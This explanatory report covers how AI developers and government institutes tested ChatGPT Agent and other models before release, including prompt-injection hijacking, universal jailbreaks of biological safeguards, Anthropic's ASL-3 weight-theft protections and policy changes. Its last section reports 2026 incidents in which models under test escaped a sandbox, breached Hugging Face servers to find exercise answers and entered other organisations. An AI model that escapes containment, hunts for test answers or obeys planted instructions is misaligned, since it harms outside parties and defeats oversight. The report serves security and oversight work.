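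A supplier with the same two flaws in a container might well have recorded them as "not affected" in a VEX file, and a careful buyer might have agreed. People triaging flaws in an agent should therefore ask what each one would let an attacker do if they already controlled the model's actions. Many more findings would then count as reachable, adding work before launch, but it is realistic to assume an attacker could have that control when an agent reads the open web.

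An attack that succeeds half the time may or may not work if it is repeated after a failure. In CAISI's earlier experiments, attacks on five hijacking tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain, so some of the tasks must have resisted nearly every attempt. OpenAI doesn't say whether repetition would have helped against ChatGPT Agent. It would hardly matter to an attacker who planted the text on a popular page, because a thousand visits by different users' agents would yield about 500 hijacked sessions.

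OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, which it could do because it hosts the product. Some users of NVIDIA's container toolkit, by contrast, waited months for a complete repair. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI retested the fix or whether anyone had exploited the flaws before CAISI found them. It published its account on 12 September, 57 days after the launch.

Hijacking has become harder since then, but it still works. CAISI, UK AISI and several AI developers analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, with results in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too. According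 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), instructions planted in outside content succeeded against OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of attempts. Even at the lowest rate, a malicious page read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 300 of them.

Developers can also limit what a hijacker gains. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026), which asked for information on securing AI agents, mentions the principle of least privilege, or giving a program only the access it needs for its task. For example, an agent booking a hotel doesn't need an open session with the user's bank.

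### Biological safeguards as a release gate

Most of the testing that OpenAI has described in detail concerned a different risk, that ChatGPT Agent might help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the product could give a novice meaningful help, but treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability as a precaution. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for severe risks, then required it to show that its safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently, so tests of those safeguards became part of the decision to release. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI took the same precaution with the reasoning model in its next major release.

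OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and banned users who kept making them. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a second model, the reasoning monitor, decided whether each response was safe to show. In OpenAI's tests, the trained model responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to break it, and the reasoning monitor caught 84% of a separate set of difficult cases. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of such prompts would get past both (12% × 16%). But a determined attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it beats every layer at once, so 2% is a poor estimate of how often such an attacker would succeed. An attack that works for almost any forbidden request is called a universal jailbreak.

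UK AISI began to attack these safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of the safeguards that were not yet public
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the monitors' chains of thought, the reasoning that they write out before reaching a decision
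- tests with particular safeguards switched off, and with account bans disabled.

With bans disabled, the testers could continue after behaviour that would have got an ordinary user banned. When one layer of safeguards was off, they could test whether the next one worked. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations in response to UK AISI's results. After UK AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the testers tried again.

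UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI addressed some by changing the product's engineering and others by fixing how the software enforced its policies. For the rest, it trained its classifiers further, for example against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by hand and with automated tools.

Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and allowed malicious content to enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have helped, because the content never reached the classifier. By testing the whole product, UK AISI found these flaws, which tests of the classifier alone would have missed.

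OpenAI also recruited 16 biosafety specialists with PhDs to attack a version of the product before launch. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they thought safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Of these 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either patched each of the 16 before launch or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures isn't public.

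| Testers | What they attacked | Findings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 biosafety specialists | Biological safeguards | 16 submissions above OpenAI's thresholds | Patched or ruled acceptable before launch |
| UK AISI | Biological safeguards | 7 universal jailbreaks | Patched before launch, with more testing to follow |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | Biological safeguards | 3 partial flaws | No fix described in the system card |
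| CAISI | Security of the released product | 2 flaws in one exploit chain | Fixed after launch |

UK AISI found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing. It started with o3, an older model, and an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by launch day but had not yet given the institute the updated system for further testing, so the release relied on OpenAI's own assurance that the patches worked.

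FAR.AI spent 40 hours on its tests. Its three attacks got past some of the safeguard layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning, which could be a single point of failure. But it found the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

OpenAI acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after the launch. It accepted this risk because such attacks are hard to find, it can ban users who look for them, and it has a bug bounty and a team for rapid repairs. OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. Near the end of testing, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation alarms, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

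*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a critical review, raises two objections. First, it questions the value of bans, since a banned user can open another account. OpenAI has measures against this, and it tested its enforcement by sending two days of the testers' traffic through the normal process, after which its staff banned the accounts. That shows the process can catch people who attack openly from one account, which is the easier case. The second objection is that OpenAI has fixed the flaws that testers found, so nobody knows how hard the next one is to find. A developer could answer this by measuring how long testers take to find another flaw after the repairs.

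### How much outside testers need to see

OpenAI has said that UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to find without its access and expertise. A patient attacker might still work out the same things, so a developer could be wrong to dismiss such a finding as unrealistic. CAISI at first judged the flaws it had found to be useless, which shows the risk of dismissing findings too early. A reasonable procedure is to search with inside access, then repeat each successful attack from an ordinary account to judge its severity.

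Anthropic also worked with both institutes, and gives a similar account in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). It provided models with no, partial and full protection, so the testers could develop an attack on the unprotected one and then adapt it to each stronger defence. It also showed them its classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a failed attempt had come close, which an ordinary attacker would have to guess.

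Each kind of access also creates risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. With grey-box access, they see part of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, and may be able to train it further. White-box access includes the weights, the training data and internal documents. Google funded the project, which covers companies and independent researchers but not government testers.

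Measured on that scale, UK AISI's access was mostly grey-box. OpenAI's list includes the monitors' reasoning and internal policy documents but no weights.

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories, including theft of the model, tampering with it and accidental exposure. One of their examples is LLaMA, a language model that Meta gave to approved researchers in 2023. Its weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Other dangers are ordinary security failures on the tester's side, such as stolen passwords or an account that stays open after the test. Black-box access also carries risk, because someone who sends enough prompts can train a partial copy of the model on the answers.

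Hurel and colleagues found no agreed definition of "sufficient access" and did not try to write one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends giving testers the minimum information necessary, and only after they have shown they can protect it. This is sensible for model weights, but a developer who decides what is necessary can also use the rule to keep testers away from weak spots. When the scope of testing is agreed, testers should have to say what they could not check without each item they request.

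The security of an agent product is easier to test safely than its biological safeguards. The RUSI levels mostly rank access to the model, whereas ordinary software flaws are in the code around it. A developer could give testers the virtual computer's source code and several test accounts at little risk, without sharing the model's weights. Testers of biological safeguards have a stronger case for access to a helpful-only model, which would be dangerous if misused.

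Testers need good security of their own for either kind of work. In August 2026 UK AISI told OpenAI that models had exceeded the permitted scope of one of its cyber evaluations. On 1 October UK AISI published an update on the changes it had made to secure its evaluations and the work that remained.

### One test before launch, or testing that continues

Both companies concluded that ongoing testing finds more than a single test does. OpenAI describes its work with UK AISI as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch. Anthropic says that sustained work lets testers uncover more complex flaws. It gives the example of a universal jailbreak, found by the government testers, that hid harmful content by encoding it. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of patching that one. Such repairs take time, and a team hired for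 the last two weeks before a launch would probably never see the result.

The product may also change during a short test. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was testing ChatGPT Agent's capabilities before release when the agent apparently began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of actions. It scored lower than the older o3 on that part of the test. Some of SecureBio's results may therefore come from a version that customers never used.

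When testing happens before launch, a finding can still stop the release, and no customer is exposed while engineers work on a fix. After launch, people already depend on the product, and the developer has much more reason to keep it running. Continuing tests can also go on for months without anyone having to declare that the product is good enough. Testers who meet the developer's engineers every week may come to share their assumptions, so an occasional test by a team that has never seen the product is still useful.

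How much testing can safely wait until after launch depends on how quickly the developer can fix flaws and whether it can undo the harm. OpenAI could fix a hosted product in a day, but the fix could not undo the harm if a hijacker had already read a user's email. Shipped containers take longer to fix, and theft of the weights is irreversible. Tests before release should therefore concentrate on theft of the weights and on software that will leave the developer's control. Tests of an agent should also include at least one serious attempt to chain hijacking with software flaws, because CAISI found such a chain so soon after launch.

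Continuing tests would be more useful for a release decision if developers published the results of each round. OpenAI published only the total for UK AISI's tests, which was seven universal jailbreaks. If successive rounds had found four, two, one and none, that would be a good sign, whereas one, two, two and two would suggest that many more remained. The effort behind each finding also matters. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

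By 2026 OpenAI had made continued testing routine. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, the company promises to keep testing after release and to reproduce, mitigate and retest each reported jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes regression tests of the later GPT-6 Astra against earlier jailbreaks.

### Testers who depend on goodwill

OpenAI's agreements with both institutes were voluntary, so neither could have stopped the launch of ChatGPT Agent. The company decided what the testers saw, when they saw it and whether to act on their findings. An outsider who tried the same attacks without an agreement would risk a ban, because OpenAI's terms forbid users from bypassing its protective measures.

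OpenAI also controls much of what the public learns. CAISI (2025) confirmed in a short statement that it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no technical detail and directed readers to the companies' own posts. The public would not have learned from that statement if OpenAI had taken a month to fix the exploit chain or had left it unfixed.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with private testers, who must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. Findings from an unreleased model are confidential. OpenAI offers to pay testers whatever their results, and some decline the money. It lists its government work separately, so these terms may not apply to CAISI or UK AISI.

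There are good reasons for some of this. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. OpenAI has also allowed private testers to publish several reports. Voluntary testing may go deeper than a legal duty would require, because a law can more easily make a company hand over a model than make its engineers meet testers every week and build special configurations for them.

Even when a developer and a government tester cooperate, the final safeguards can go untested. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking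 the final version. An agreement could require a successful retest by the same testers before release, and a later launch date if the retest can't take place.

Government testers also depend on their own governments' priorities. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and that it has also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A developer that relies on a government institute for its deepest security tests may need a private team ready to take over if those priorities change again.

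## Anthropic's ASL-3 standard: protecting the weights as a condition of release

The government institutes that tested ChatGPT Agent had no power to stop its launch. A developer can instead commit not to release a model until certain conditions are met. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. One condition was strong protection of the model's weights against theft.

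Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the policy worked when the company first applied this condition. The policy set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for better protection if a model had them. The threshold at issue in 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a new model reached a threshold, or Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had, the company had to move it to a higher AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse through the product, and a security standard, which covers theft of the weights. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, whose security standard is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers.

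The two standards depend on each other. Anthropic's experts thought a model would mostly help a weapon-maker through long, repeated conversations, so the company's product safeguards try to detect and block those. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, where Anthropic can't filter or see the conversations or ban anyone. Cohere's framework, by contrast, doesn't tie how well the weights are protected to how dangerous a model is.

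### Which attackers the standard covers

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy lists the attackers this covers.

| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3 security? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| State programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic | Yes |
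| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Insiders who have that access or can request it | No, since 14 May 2025 |
| Insiders working for a state | No |
| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attack chains from zero-days | No |

Anthropic left the strongest outside attackers out of the standard's scope because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That is plausible for weapons, since a state with a weapons programme has its own scientists. A state might also steal a model to catch up in AI, but Anthropic didn't write the standard to address that danger.

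The last row depends on an estimate that may be out of date. In 2025 it was reasonable to assume that few groups could find unknown flaws and chain them together. AI tools have since made this easier, as Jeremy Brown's discovery of the Terrarium flaw suggests. A criminal gang that builds such a chain with an AI model's help still lacks state-level resources, so the standard covers attacks by it. ASL-3 has therefore become harder to meet, although its wording on this point has not changed.

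### How Anthropic was to check its own protection

The standard asks for three kinds of outside or independent checking. First, someone independent should validate the threat modelling, which is Anthropic's account of who might attack and by what route. Anthropic lists six routes, including employees' laptops, software suppliers and break-ins at its offices. A company that has overlooked a route can pass every test of the others and still be open to attack through the one it missed.

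An audit should then examine a sample of the controls to see whether they work in practice. If two people must approve any access to the weights, an auditor might pick past requests at random and look for the second approval. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff had bypassed the rule in 5% of requests. A sample of 25 would have a 72% chance of including at least one bypass (1 − 0.95²⁵), and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. If staff had bypassed the rule only once in a thousand requests, a sample of 60 would include no bypass 94% of the time. Sampling is therefore good at detecting frequent lapses but can easily miss a rare one, and a thief may need only one.

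Finally, expert red-teamers should periodically attack the whole organisation. They might begin with a deceptive email to a researcher and never touch the inference engine. Anthropic wanted people with strong reputations who had done well in hacking competitions. Broad tests are better than the container tests that Cohere buys for finding out whether someone could steal the weights, because a thief will choose the easiest of the six routes.

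The standard's wording is weaker than this list suggests. Anthropic had to "develop plans" to audit and test, and it "expected" the plans to include these elements. A company could meet that requirement on launch day with a schedule and no results. Anthropic went further, reporting that its red-team exercises had found gaps in its controls and that outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and made important suggestions. It also holds security certifications, some of which required audits. Its report doesn't name the auditors, describe what they found or give the results of a sample audit of the new controls.

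### Claude Opus 4 and the new controls

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, though it hadn't concluded that it had, because the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on related tests and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic's policy allows it to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and the company said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

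Anthropic started preparing before the result was in, so its rule didn't visibly delay the launch. A release gate should work this way when a company plans well. The launch therefore provides little evidence of what Anthropic would have done if the model had been ready before the protections were.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Under the two-person rule, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time, and the permission expires automatically. A criminal who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs someone else's approval. Anthropic's computers run only approved programs, which blocks much ordinary malware. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and Claude helps staff check routine changes. Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related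 jobs, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the standard anticipated.

#### Why a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

Most of these controls are common among security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considers it more unusual to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The limit takes advantage of the weights' very large file size, since most of what thieves steal from companies, such as passwords or contracts, is small.

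Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but Cohere's Command A+ has 218 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 436 gigabytes. The time to copy them is the size divided by the speed:

Time = size ÷ speed

Thieves can shorten the transfer by storing each parameter less precisely, often with little loss of quality. The table shows transfer times at three illustrative speeds.

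| Outgoing speed | Full weights, 436 GB | Weights compressed to a quarter, 109 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 GB per second (a fast network link) | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 10 MB per second | 12 hours | 3 hours |
| 1 MB per second | 5 days | 30 hours |

At the fast link's speed, a thief would finish copying the weights before a security engineer had opened the alert. At the lowest speed, Anthropic's staff would have at least a day to notice the traffic and cut it off. A ten-page document would still take only about a second to send, so most employees would barely notice the limit.

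The limit works only if someone monitors the traffic, and it can't be lower than the traffic the company needs. A service that produced a million tokens a second would send roughly 4 MB of text each second. A thief who could hide the compressed weights among the answers and send them at that rate would have them all in under eight hours. Anthropic also has to move whole models to the data centres that serve its customers. This requires exceptions to the limit, which a thief would look for first. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a hard drive.

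Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected "over time" to make them low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet that low at launch. Setting them up forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It also listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as future work.

Testers can check this kind of control without putting the model at risk. The developer places a file of random numbers, the same size as the real weights, in the same storage. The red team tries to steal the file, and the developer records how much of it had left the storage when someone raised the alarm. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included planting fake weights to detect intruders and having outside experts simulate theft by insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

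### The insider footnote

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote in the policy, a revision it called minor. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3. The new text excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, defined as someone who has access to systems that process model weights or can request it. ASL-3 now covered only "basic" insiders, who don't have that access and can't request it.

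Critics disputed that the change was minor. The people with access are the ones best placed to steal the weights, and outsiders can't tell how many there are. At a company whose main work is training and running models, they could include much of the technical staff. The timing also raised the question of whether Anthropic's protections would have met the old wording. If not, the change spared Anthropic a delay or a breach of its own policy, but if they would have, the company had no urgent need to make it. Anthropic may simply have reconsidered the threat while preparing for the launch, and nothing it has published shows which explanation is right.

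Anthropic gave two reasons in the list of changes at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The danger from amateur weapon-makers depends on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that the risk doesn't change much if a relatively small number of employees could steal the weights. The other threshold that called for ASL-3 security concerned models able to automate some AI research, but there Anthropic worried mainly that the model itself might sabotage the company's work, which doesn't involve theft.

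The first reason holds if the thief keeps the weights or sells them quietly to one buyer. It is much weaker if the thief publishes them, as somebody did with Meta's LLaMA. A single theft would then reach as many people as a jailbreak could, and no patch could undo it.

The change may have made less practical difference than the wording suggests. Organised criminals are still in scope, and they often break in by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic therefore has to defend against a criminal using a researcher's credentials, even though it needn't defend against the researcher. The two-person rule and the limit on outgoing data help against both. The researcher still has an advantage, since colleagues are more likely to approve a request from someone they know and trust. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

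### Weights in other companies' data centres

A later dispute concerned the same footnote. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres hold copies of the weights. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that this put the company in breach. ASL-3 is meant to protect against corporate espionage teams. A team at one of the three cloud companies, with a senior executive's support, would have nearly unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought it could extract the weights from their memory without much trouble.

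Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised to do. He didn't think the company had been especially reckless, and he put the chance that any of the three would think an attack worth the risk within a year at only about 6%.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 to every cloud environment and has made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, considered the scenario outside the policy because cloud company staff with authorised access count as insiders. He also doubted that such espionage teams exist. Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read "insider" that way. When Habryka pressed the point, Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that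 even after asking around he didn't know why the footnote referred to access to systems instead.

Those two readings differ a lot. A technician who services a server may have access to a system that processes weights without permission to read them. Under the footnote's literal wording, the technician is a sophisticated insider and out of scope, but on Karnofsky's reading the technician is in scope and Anthropic has to be protected against them. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was protected, but said the judgement wasn't his to make.

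The exchange supports the critics who call the standard vague. If a senior figure at the company can't say for certain whom a key footnote covers, an outside auditor can't test against it either. Earlier versions of the policy were more specific about controls, but in October 2024 Anthropic replaced those details with a description of the outcome it wanted, on the grounds that particular measures go out of date. That is a fair reason, since a fixed list from 2023 would probably have left out a limit on outgoing data. But outsiders can check whether a control exists more easily than whether a company is "highly protected".

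Anthropic has published more about its weight security than most software buyers see, including the full text of the standard, a summary of its controls and comparisons between versions of the policy. Readers cannot use these documents to verify that the controls work. Clinton had good reason to withhold details of a partner's defences, because publishing them would help thieves. An outside auditor could confirm which groups of people the tests imitated, and whether they included cloud staff, without describing any defences.

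### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral promise

Karnofsky had told Habryka that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3, a complete rewrite. The earlier policy committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic dropped this commitment but did not weaken any protection it already had.

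Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do, and that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

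The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends to the whole industry. The table gives the parts that concern security, as of version 3.4 (July 2026). RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights in security levels, and its level 4 is meant to stop much stronger attackers than ASL-3 is.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
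|---|---|---|
| Helps novices make known chemical or biological weapons | At least its present ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly RAND level 4 |
| Automates AI research | Ambitious security research projects, and logs of all critical development work | Roughly RAND level 4, and protection against insiders with the highest access |

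For the most capable models, Anthropic's security recommendations for the industry cover threats from the insiders it excluded from its ASL-3 standard in 2025, and from a company's chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't promise to follow these recommendations by itself.

Anthropic's argument applies better to some safeguards than to protecting weights. A filter that refuses more requests may send customers to a less careful competitor, in which case the company loses business and the world is no safer. Stolen weights could give that competitor a frontier model for almost nothing, so a company that wants to stay ahead has its own reasons to prevent theft, whatever others do. The argument still has some force for weights, because reaching level 4 could take a long time and slow every researcher's work, and a competitor could pull ahead meanwhile.

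Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay. The promise applies if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon do so has strong safety measures. In the second case, Anthropic's own measures must be at least as strong. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

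#### Risk reports as a check on the company

Anthropic has replaced the old rule with a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers its models pose, the protections in place and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, must also approve it.

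Outside reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust approves the choice of reviewer. They receive an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days, including on whether the company was right to withhold what it did. This would address much of the criticism that outsiders can't verify anything. But a review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic says it is working towards wider review.

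The reports also constrain releases less than the rule they replaced. Anthropic doesn't publish one with each release, although it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Reviewers receive a report after the executives have approved it, within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Their objections can embarrass the company over a decision it has already made and may well influence the next one, but they don't delay a launch.

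### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests.

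Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, is moving technical staff to security and alignment, and is building new computing systems to protect the weights.

It makes sense to improve security before pretraining because the weights exist long before release. A thief who copied them a month before launch would have nearly the finished product, so a check at release would come too late. New storage and network rules are also easier to put in place before thousands of processors start reading and writing the files.

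*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is done. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, where it told investors that it had put off pretraining a model for more than a month to harden its defences against theft of the weights. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The legal risk also makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, and the prospectus shows that weight theft was the original concern.

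Amodei called six weeks substantial, since US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could lose much of its lead during the delay. But the delay will probably have little effect on when the first dangerous model appears, because other companies keep training.

The security work would be worth doing even if the delay gave the world no extra time. Its value depends on how much harder the weights are to steal in January than they were in November. Anthropic could measure this by having the same outside red team attack before and after the work, with the same scope and number of days. It could then publish how far the team got each time.

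Amodei also asked for a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the rule Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every developer. It would therefore remove the company's main objection to its old promise, that less careful competitors would take the lead if Anthropic alone kept it.

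## Test environments that failed in 2026, and the delay of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic's security work before pretraining was meant to keep thieves out, but incidents in 2026 showed that an unreleased model can also attack from the inside. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic entered the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's models did so by escaping a sandbox that the company had checked. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it strengthened the systems in which it trains and tests models.

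### Why a sandbox needs its own attack tests

Before a release, developers measure how well a model can break into software to decide what safeguards it needs. They often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model and the target are both in a sandbox. The companies in these exercises are fictional and the data is worthless, so developers had some reason to think the sandbox needed little protection.

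But the sandbox also has to contain the model. Developers switch off the filters that screen customers' requests, because a filter that blocked attacks would hide what the model can do. They run the exercises before release, when they don't yet know how capable the model is. The exercises also reward persistence in getting round obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system the company's models run in.

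Developers run such exercises thousands of times, so an escape that is unlikely in any one run can become likely overall. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of an escape, the chance of at least one would be 63% over 1,000 runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 99% over 5,000. Human testers with two weeks can't search that much. *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), by JFrog, which makes the software that failed at OpenAI, puts the computing behind that incident at three million GPU hours, or more than 340 years on a single GPU.

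### A sandbox that passed its tests

OpenAI's exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages through one internal service, JFrog's Artifactory, which connected to the internet to download them.

In July 2026 models taking these tests found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a few other services without permission. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, its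 flagship public model at the time, played a smaller part. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but it doesn't describe the tests. The sandbox's design suggests how it could pass a test and still fail. A tester who tried to connect directly from the sandbox to the internet would have been blocked. However, the models could reach the package service, which could connect to the internet. A test of a model container similarly misses NVIDIA's toolkit. A vulnerability scan wouldn't have helped, since the flaws were zero-days.

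OpenAI had already repaired the service once. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the models' activity crashed the service. OpenAI then blocked the flaw it had found, withdrew the credentials the models had used and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day models reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

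NVIDIA's first toolkit repair failed in a similar way, because it closed the known route but left others open. OpenAI's account of those days lists several mitigations but no new test attack on the repaired service. Restarting a test should require separate approval from a named person who can refuse. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

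Better monitoring would probably have limited the damage. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and linked it to the breach a day later.

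The exercises also contributed to the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. A model that can't succeed honestly and has a large budget for trying has more reason to look outside the exercise.

#### JFrog's patch

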